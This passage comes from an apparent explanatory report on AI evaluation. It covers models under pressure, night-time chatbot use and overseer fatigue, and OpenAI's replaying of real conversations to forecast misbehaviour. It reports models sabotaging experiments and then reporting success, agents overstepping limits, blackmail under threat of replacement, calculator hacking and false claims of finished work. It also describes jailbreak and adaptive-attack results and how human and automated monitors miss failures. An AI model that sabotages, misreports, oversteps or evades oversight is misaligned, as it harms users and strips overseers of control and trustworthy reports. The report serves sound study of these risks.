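These numbers do not rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The numbers do complicate the earlier result about tests, because Gemini showed no sign of behaving better when it suspected one. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

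### Agents that work for hours without review

Long programming jobs can combine several of these pressures. The essay on "unhinged" configurations describes a popular method in which a short script gives an agent the same prompt repeatedly until the task is done. People often leave these scripts running overnight, with instructions to continue until every requirement is met. If a requirement is impossible, the agent is in much the same position as Ling and colleagues' investment managers, except that nobody has designed the situation or is recording the result.

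Checking only the start of a long run may give false reassurance. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, eight models followed the rules for the first ten periods. Violations began abruptly when the target changed, so a monitor looking for a gradual rise would usually have noticed too late.

There is less direct evidence from real long runs. The essay cites Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's behavior during ordinary programming work inside the company. In one case, it used a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired. In another, one of its processes seemed to have broken, and it shut down every process belonging to the user. These incidents show that recklessness can occur without a staged dilemma, but not how often, or whether it becomes more common after several hours.

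Newer models may handle blocked tasks much better than older ones. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their limits when a task is very difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in real products, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A developer who assumed the newer model would behave like the older one would have greatly overestimated how often it oversteps.

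Progress has been uneven, however. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's November 2026 models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but other software that uses the models may lack those instructions.

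Suppose an agent cannot find last month's sales file at 2 a.m. and uses an estimate instead. If its report mentions the missing file, the user can correct the figures in the morning. If not, the logs record the run as a success, and the developer also loses a record of how the model behaves when a file is missing.

A good final report can't rule out sabotage. In one of Lynch and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment and then reported that the job had finished successfully. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions about what had run. Reviewers of long runs therefore need the record of the agent's actions as well as its summary.

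### Attackers who adapt

The prompts in a fixed attack set are written before the test, so the test doesn't cover a determined attacker who changes the next attempt after seeing why the last one failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attempts to bypass or hijack language models. In their original tests, which typically used fixed or weak attacks, most of these defences had attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and put more effort into them, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Many attackers have less skill and computing power than these researchers, and a company can ban accounts that keep attacking. Even so, the original near-zero rates mostly reflected the attacks used in those tests.

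A persistent attacker can succeed without much skill. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues used software to try up to 10,000 variations of each harmful request. At least one variation worked for 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so these percentages don't describe current products.

For newer models, the public evidence is often how many hours an attack took. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at AISI needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a general way around its safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that outside testers confirmed the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not check that version properly.

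OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, based on its own tests and on internal and external attack campaigns. That is encouraging, but six hours for one model cannot be compared directly with a better test result for another. A useful comparison would give skilled attackers the same requests, access and number of hours with both models, and publish their success rates beside those of a fixed attack set.

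### Converting a calm score into a pressured one

Multiplying calm scores by a standard factor does not reliably predict how models behave under pressure. On average, PropensityBench's misuse rates were about 2.5 times as high with pressure as without. Multiplying Gemini 2.0 Flash's calm rate by that factor gives about 9%, but its measured rate under pressure was 77.8%. The same calculation for Qwen 3 8B gives an impossible 146%.

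Giving each model its own factor does not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 had a calm rate of zero in both of Ling and colleagues' main settings, so any factor would still predict zero under pressure. Under rising targets, its rate over the whole run was 66.7% for investments and zero for wages. Small changes to one scenario can matter just as much. When Anthropic kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to zero. To learn how a model behaves under a particular pressure, a developer has to test that model under that pressure.

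## What changes at night, for users and for overseers

A model's parameters are the same at 3 a.m. as at noon, but different people may be writing to it about different things, and fewer people may be awake to check its replies. Researchers have plenty of data on users at night, mostly counts of topics, but very little on overseers.

### What people ask at night

In *It's About Time* (2025), Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues sorted 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot by hour and device. They sampled about 144,000 conversations a day from January to September 2025, leaving out business and school accounts. Software assigned each conversation a topic, and the researchers ranked the topics for every hour. On computers, work ranked first between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while religion and philosophy rose late at night and stayed high until dawn. On phones, health ranked first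 at every hour.

A topic can rise in a ranking even as fewer people ask about it. Suppose Copilot has 100 conversations about work and 20 about religion at 3 p.m., and 10 about work and 15 about religion at 3 a.m. Religion ranks above work at 3 a.m. only because conversations about work fell by more.

A later Microsoft study reports shares of health queries, which are more informative. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 and found that questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing became more prominent in the evening and at night. In *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah report that emotional wellbeing accounted for 3.4% of health queries in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night.

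Some of this rise may come from people switching to their phones, where emotional conversations are 75% more common than on computers, but the switch is unlikely to explain all of it. For the device alone to produce a rise from 3.4% to 5.2%, phones would have to account for less than a fifth of daytime queries, even if they accounted for every night-time one. The researchers suggest other reasons, including low mood in the evening, more time to think and closed clinics.

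No human read the conversations. Software removed personal details and briefly summarised each one without the user's own words, and the researchers analysed the summaries. This protects privacy, but a summary such as "asks about chest pain" could describe a calm student or a terrified husband. The study also has no record of what happened to the users. It provides good evidence that the mix of conditions shifts at night, but none about whether Copilot handles that mix well.

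Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, looked at who uses ChatGPT at night. Their 766 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in a questionnaire about recent symptoms of depression. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. If all participants had had the same number of conversations, those with such symptoms would account for about a third of the night-time conversations and a quarter of the rest. A sample taken only by day would therefore somewhat under-represent them.

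Sehgal and colleagues could not tell why these people wrote at night, but they mention insomnia, loneliness, shift work and caring for others as possible reasons. ChatGPT suggested professional help at similar rates in health conversations with people who had more symptoms (16.9%) and those with fewer (16.0%). These rates cover all hours, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's replies change at night.

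The evidence on tone is weaker. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) examined English messages that users sent to SimSimi, a chatbot for casual conversation, and to ChatGPT through a research website. Software labelled the messages for toxicity, profanity, insults and threats. The paper reports that harmful speech was most frequent between midnight and 6 a.m., at 2.61% for SimSimi and 0.45% for ChatGPT.

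However, the figures for the five parts of the day add up to the paper's totals for the whole day, 7.72% and 1.39%, so they must be shares of all messages, not rates within each period. About a third of the harmful labels fell between midnight and 6 a.m., which is a quarter of the day. If a third of all messages also arrived in those hours, users were no ruder at night. The researchers also converted times by country, although the United States has several time zones, so they may have counted some American evening messages as night-time ones.

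Even a correct rate would be a poor measure of danger, because most of the labels were for general rudeness and swearing. A politely worded farewell note would probably not count as harmful.

### Why people turn to a chatbot instead of a person

The 53 people who described a mental health crisis to Ajmani and colleagues gave reasons that can't be learned from counts by hour. Of these people, 32% had no professional or friend they could reach at the time, including some with a regular therapist. One clinician pointed out that crises also happen outside office hours, and the researchers cite earlier work in which suicide attempts peaked between midnight and 3 a.m. But 33% feared that a person would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden. One respondent was having problems with their boyfriend, who was their only support.

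Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already in clinical care, and the most common reason they gave for using AI was not wanting to be a burden. Longer clinic hours would therefore help some night-time users, but many would still write to a chatbot. A lack of available help and the wish not to be a burden also overlap at night, since calling a friend at 3 a.m. usually means waking them.

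Helplines stay open at night, yet more than half of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had never tried one. No respondent reported contacting a helpline after the conversation they described, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent found the repeated advice frustrating. Tests that count a reply as safe because it names a crisis line therefore don't measure whether the user is likely to call.

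Outcomes were often better than this suggests. After talking to the chatbot, 60% of respondents took a step that clinicians would encourage, such as using a coping exercise, contacting a professional or talking to someone they knew. Another 16% went to sleep. One person calmed down enough to call their therapist in the morning. These results are weak evidence about the nights when users are in most danger, because the respondents mostly remembered the conversation as satisfying and only four said active suicidal thoughts were the reason for it.

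To protect privacy, Ajmani and colleagues did not ask for transcripts, so they know the chatbots' replies only from what respondents later remembered. A respondent could describe a reply as comforting even though it had fed their fears.

Ajmani and colleagues also want rules that prohibit training on crisis conversations, limit sharing and let users delete their records. Suicide-related acts are crimes in some countries, and people whose disclosures leak can lose a job or benefits. These are strong reasons, but such rules would keep some of the most informative night-time conversations out of the training data. Developers would have to rely more on simulated crises and on volunteers who share their records, and those volunteers may not be typical. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people with more serious conditions were less keen on having a chatbot escalate a crisis, and they may be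 equally reluctant to let a reviewer read about one.

### What tiredness, thin staffing and alerts do to a reviewer

A chat log records when the user wrote, but not how tired the reviewer was. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* cites laboratory research in which lack of sleep weakened response inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulsive or habitual reaction. An overseer who has clicked "approve" all evening needs this ability when a dangerous request appears. Psychologists also describe a "vigilance decrement", in which people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them.

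The 97% approval rate for Claude Code mentioned earlier combines all hours, and splitting it by hour might reveal little. If one request in 1,000 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who approves everything approves 100%. That gap would be easy to miss among ordinary differences between daytime and nighttime work. A company could learn more by testing users at different hours with fake requests that they should refuse, and counting how many they approve.

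Thin staffing can cause errors even if nobody is tired. Suppose eight reviewers handle 240 flagged conversations an hour by day, which gives them two minutes for each. At night, flagged conversations fall to 120 an hour, but only two reviewers are on duty. They can cut their time to one minute per conversation and risk more mistakes, or keep to two minutes and fall behind by 60 conversations every hour. If they keep to two minutes, 480 conversations are waiting after eight hours, and someone who wrote at 2 a.m. may wait until morning.

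Frequent false alarms make careful review harder still. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents, ten of which are dangerous. It flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. Someone who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99% of the time, so reviewers learn to dismiss them.

Training may matter as well as the time of day. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* followed 87 Romanian hospital nurses who used software that warns of deteriorating patients. Of these, 44 used it as the procedure required. The share was 70.3% among nurses with training in AI governance and 36.0% among those without. The two groups had similar night-shift workloads and had reviewed similar numbers of alerts, so those factors probably don't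 explain the gap. But they differed in qualifications and in the audit feedback they received, so training may not be the whole cause. The comparison doesn't show whether the same nurses followed the procedure less often at night.

Hospitals could compare outcomes by day and by night, such as how many patients survive a cardiac arrest. Lower survival at night could come from tired or scarce staff, but also from sicker patients or from arrests that went unnoticed while a patient seemed to be asleep. Only tiredness and short staffing would have a clear parallel among people who review AI systems.

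There is no direct evidence on how AI overseers perform at night. The claim that they miss more failures than daytime reviewers rests on analogy with other kinds of work and on sleep research. The claim is reasonable, but nobody can use it to calculate how many failures a night shift misses.

### Joint Activity Testing

There is better evidence on how people respond when an AI system misleads them. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, developed a method called Joint Activity Testing in 2020. They explain it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A tester chooses cases of increasing difficulty from the relevant field, including some that the AI handles well, some badly and some very badly. People work through them with and without the AI, and the tester compares their performance at each level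 of AI accuracy instead of averaging all the results.

In the largest study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past cases from intensive care. For each case, they saw the patient's vital signs and test results and rated how concerned they were. Some cases came without AI help. In others, the AI gave a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care, marked relevant data, or did both. Participants did well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

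When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53–67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96–120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients without AI, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose their average concern without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 100% loss removes the gap, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that they worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

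An average could easily hide this. If the AI helped by 60% in 95 of 100 cases and harmed by 108% in the other five, the average would still be a gain of about 52%. A hospital that saw only the average would buy the system, and its staff would do badly in the five cases where they most needed to disagree with it.

The result is more worrying for human oversight because the nurses had handled some of these cases easily without AI. If a reviewer and an AI monitor each miss 10% of dangerous cases, together they will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, as a company might assume. But if the reviewer follows the monitor whenever it is wrong, together they will still miss 10%.

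Marking the relevant data did little to protect people from a wrong prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Instead of blaming laziness, Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest from further analysis that participants often could not tell when the prediction was wrong.

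Most of the participants were undergraduates doing a course activity, and a wrong answer could not harm a real patient. Experienced nurses on a ward might be more sceptical, although the researchers write that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes. The study shows that misleading AI can impair people's judgement, but it did not test whether tiredness or night work makes the effect larger. Repeating the same cases at 2 p.m. and 3 a.m., after an hour of false alarms, would help to answer that. It would also be slow and expensive, and the researchers admit that their method is already slower and more expensive than automated tests.

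### Monitors that do not tire

Companies could reply that software should monitor messages at night. An automated monitor applies the same calculation to its ten-thousandth message as to its first, and it can check far more messages than any team of people. For routine screening, this is an advantage over a tired person.

The monitor still depends on people's earlier decisions, because developers usually train or check it against human labels. Microsoft, for example, had clinical scientists label a sample of health conversations to validate its software. If reviewers mislabelled subtle messages because they were tired or rushed, a monitor trained on those labels may repeat the mistake at every hour. If they labelled only daytime messages, the monitor may do worse on the mix of messages sent at night.

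Someone also has to choose how suspicious a message must be before the monitor raises an alert. A company with only two reviewers at night may raise that threshold to keep the queue manageable. The monitor will then let more borderline cases through, even though the software is working as designed.

The right response to an alert depends on what is at stake. Software can block an agent from deleting a database and hold the request until morning, which loses a few hours' work. A person who may be about to harm themselves can't wait for the day shift. The chatbot can offer help at once, but someone available and able to judge the case must decide whether to involve another person. The nursing study suggests that a mistaken "low risk" score shown beside the conversation could mislead whoever is deciding.

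### When users and overseers are both affected

When it is night for the user, a company can pass the conversation to reviewers in a time zone where it is daytime. Only about 22% of the Copilot health conversations came from the United States, so a service like this has users awake at all hours. This handover is harder when the reviewer doesn't know the user's language or the local emergency services, and only about 45% of those conversations were in English.

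When serious cases are more common at night and reviewers also miss more of them then, daytime tests can understate the overall miss rate. In a hypothetical example, 20% of a chatbot's conversations take place at night, but they include 40% of the serious cases. Reviewers miss 10% of serious cases by day and 40% at night. A daytime test would give a miss rate of 10%, and weighting the two rates by overall traffic would give 16%. The true rate is 22%, because serious cases are concentrated in the hours when reviewers perform worst. A company would need its own rates by hour to calculate this properly.

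With programming agents, the user and the overseer are often the same person, so moving the review to another time zone doesn't help. A programmer working at 2 a.m. may write a vague instruction and then approve the action that follows from it. A second reviewer who is awake could catch the mistake. A rule that holds irreversible actions until morning could also help, provided the programmer can't switch it off during the night.

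## Replaying real conversations with a new model before release

A chatbot company's logs already contain conversations from 2 a.m., very long conversations and messages from people in distress. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation for using such records before a launch. An unreleased model writes new replies to messages that users sent to an older model, and the company uses these replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave.

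### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user wrote to ChatGPT in January about his insomnia, and in his seventh message asked whether he could double his dose of sleeping tablets. GPT-5.2 answered him at the time. In March, OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would answer. The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Software picks users' messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, here the question about the dose, and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
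2. The unreleased model writes a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company does not yet track.
4. The company adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grading instructions. A grading model then counts how often each kind occurs in the new replies, and these rates are the forecast.
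5. After the release, the company applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The user never sees the new reply, so a dangerous answer about the tablets can't harm him. The software picks individual messages, so a conversation with a hundred messages from the user has a hundred chances of being included. Long conversations therefore get much more weight than in benchmarks made up mostly of single questions.

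The check in step 5 can't reveal grading errors. If the grading model overlooks half of the dangerous answers about medicines, it will do so before and after the release. The forecast could then exactly match the rate measured after release, even though both are half the true rate. The grading model also relies on the chain of thought to detect deception, so it would miss more cases if future models stopped writing down what they intend.

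### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as encouraging emotional dependence or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

A developer first wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. In 13 cases, a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next and OpenAI had a set of difficult prompts for that behaviour. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did in 7 (54%). Part of this gap comes from extremism, where every model had passed all the difficult prompts, so the prompts gave no direction. This accounts for three of their six misses. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10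 for deployment simulation and 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, they are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts of the rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table gives the rate per 100,000 replies for seven of the behaviours.

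| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
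| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The table includes the worst misses, so it looks less favourable than the full list of 20 behaviours. But a developer could have made a forecast without simulation by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this simpler forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours. On the study's main measure, which scores how surprising the real counts are under each forecast, it had no overall advantage (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of one).

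Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of unchanged rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is a strength, since assuming no change would have missed the tripling of false reports about tools. But a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change. The simulation forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

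The forecasts closest to crises also rest on few cases. OpenAI used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. If each supplied one replayed message, the forecast for delusions and mania came from about six bad replies, so chance alone could explain why the measured rate was higher than forecast. The forecast for emotional dependence came from about 21 bad replies, too many for chance to explain a measured rate three times the forecast.

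The team made forecasts without having seen the outcome only for GPT-5.4. It registered a first set before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered a second set one day before looking at the results. The first set, the only one that could have informed the launch, did not clearly beat the difficult prompts at estimating rates (p = 0.13). The final version's advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), after the team had corrected errors that had favoured its own method. The team published all three versions.

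Evidence that the method finds new faults comes from a single case. The automated search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release, and OpenAI knows of no other new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the search would find a rarer fault. When OpenAI searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, it found no new kind of misbehaviour. This rules out only kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and only if the search detects anything that happens at least ten times.

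### Why the forecasts miss

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The replay did not reproduce the rates measured in real use, as a perfect simulation would have, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since dealt with that difference, so if the team is right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

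The other source of error is that people's conversations change, and better software can't remove it. In a replay, each condition is as common as it was in the old traffic. If a large earthquake makes messages about an unfolding disaster twenty times as common, the same model's failures in replying to them become twenty times as common too, and the forecast is too low.

Seasons have a similar effect. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, which includes Christmas and New Year. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour between 12 and 26 March, when school assignments, for example, were probably more common.

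New tools cause a harder problem because old conversations contain no examples of their use. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, which are continuously running agents. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps a user connects. Chat logs from that spring include no conversations to replay with an agent that has managed someone's email for a month. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results with successive GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method can handle such a large change.

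For a typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest variations were between models. Some of the weekly variation came from shifts in traffic, and some may have come from OpenAI updating the models' standing instructions and making other adjustments. The study can't separate the two. A forecast that looks wrong for one fortnight might therefore have been right for another.

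Williams and colleagues now suspect that OpenAI should replay only the most recent conversations, because these are more likely to resemble those after the launch. But a longer period would cover more seasons and unusual events.

### Whether models take the replay for a test

A replayed conversation starts with a real person's words, so it should contain fewer clues that it is a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of standard evaluations, largely because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

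This measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. GPT-5.2 remarked in its chain of thought that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (covert work against its developer's intentions). On both measures, replayed traffic was much closer to real use.

However, the comparison favoured the method because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the conversations it replayed. In a real forecast, an older model wrote them, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own. This experiment could not show whether that happens. GPT-5.2 is also a year old, so the result may not hold for current models.

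### What the replay leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations are a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic, and some of the filters probably remove conversations held under stress more often than calm ones. People may well withhold their data, or open a temporary chat, when a subject is painful or could get them into trouble. OpenAI is right to leave such conversations out, but its forecasts then apply only to conversations people are willing to share.

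The study left out conversations with attachments, which OpenAI's software could not yet process, so it misses users who photograph an empty pill bottle or upload a letter from a hospital. It also left out business accounts, programming in Codex, and any companion or counselling app that another company has built on OpenAI's models through the API. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer.

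Each replay ends after one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. Suppose a new model is slightly too willing to agree with a user's suspicions about his family. In real use, thirty such replies could build on one another. In the replay, the first twenty-nine come from the older model, which may have been more careful and left the new model with a calmer conversation than its own replies would have produced. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not make OpenAI's estimates meaningfully better. That is reassuring for typical traffic, but an average over all traffic could hide better estimates for the few conversations where a problem builds up slowly.

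The method also cannot reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Oversampling risky conversations could lower this limit.

The published rates also combine all replies. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm or suicide was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. If one message in 1,000 came from a person at risk, and all the unsafe replies were to those messages, then 3.7% of replies to people at risk would have been unsafe. OpenAI could estimate that rate by first sorting the replayed messages by condition, if it had enough of them.

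### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model write the tools' responses. When the agent tries to open a file, for instance, this second model generates the file's likely contents.

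Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, using GPT-5.5 to replay work that GPT-5.4 had done. They gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

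That is a large improvement, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that ran the simulator, so a stronger judge might have detected more. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks and misbehaved at close to its real rates.

The record of the original run can also include a service that failed halfway through, so the replay can reproduce tool failures that many tests leave out. The replay is less useful when the new model takes a different path. If GPT-5.5 contacts a service that GPT-5.4 never touched, the simulator's response is a guess, and developers often most want to study these departures. The tasks also came only from people who work at an AI company, and were limited to those for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. They are weak evidence about what happens when an inexperienced programmer leaves an agent running overnight.

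### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private conversations.

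*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a rare problem from a common one, but would struggle to detect a doubling in a problem's rate.

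WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work. Long conversations are scarce in the sample: about two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who agree to publish their chats may also hold back whatever they would least like others to read.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, working without it raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for one behaviour, hiding uncertainty.

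A public collection also allows comparisons between companies, which can't exchange their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to mark any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether WildChat captures high-stakes behaviour or Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Nobody has yet checked WildChat forecasts against another company's private traffic.

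### Who can obtain the private logs

The best forecasts need recent private conversations, which generally only the developer has. In late 2026 some companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, but the published terms are not mainly about users' conversations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can redact the team's findings but can't veto them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

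In November, OpenAI named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The list does not include users' chat logs, although training data could contain some conversations. The first assessments deal mainly with models during training and internal use. For instance, Apollo Research will examine whether models tried to undermine safeguards during use by OpenAI staff.

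Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx made a similar criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

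Investigators who see only a small part of the logs can miss behaviour recorded elsewhere. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the letter, OpenAI gave the outside investigators data on only one week of the operation. Even a flawless analysis of that week could not have ruled out different behaviour in the other weeks.

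A company could protect privacy by running an outsider's grading instructions on its own logs and returning only the rates, much as OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce patterns from their users' chats. The outsider would still need to know which conversations the company had left out.

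## Sampling rare conditions more often and correcting for it

Replaying more messages would let deployment simulation detect rarer failures, but the number of messages needed grows quickly as failures get rarer. When a developer counts failures in a random sample, the typical relative error of her estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of trials and p is the failure rate. For an error of 10%, she needs enough trials to expect about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million trials. Even at one cent per trial, she would spend a million dollars to measure one kind of failure. For a rate of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the number at about 100 billion trials.

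Statisticians have cheaper methods. They produce the rare cases more often than they occur, and then correct the count.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. She then combines the groups' failure rates in the same weighted sum as before. Because she uses the traffic shares only in that sum, she can choose how many conversations to take from each group.

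Take the invented chatbot from earlier, with 99.8% ordinary conversations that fail in 1 of 10,000 cases and 0.2% crisis conversations that fail in 1 of 20. A proportional sample of 10,000 contains 20 crisis conversations. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, she should instead make each group's sample proportional to its share times its standard deviation. For an outcome that is either a failure or not, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)):

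ordinary: 0.998 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.00998

crisis: 0.002 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00044

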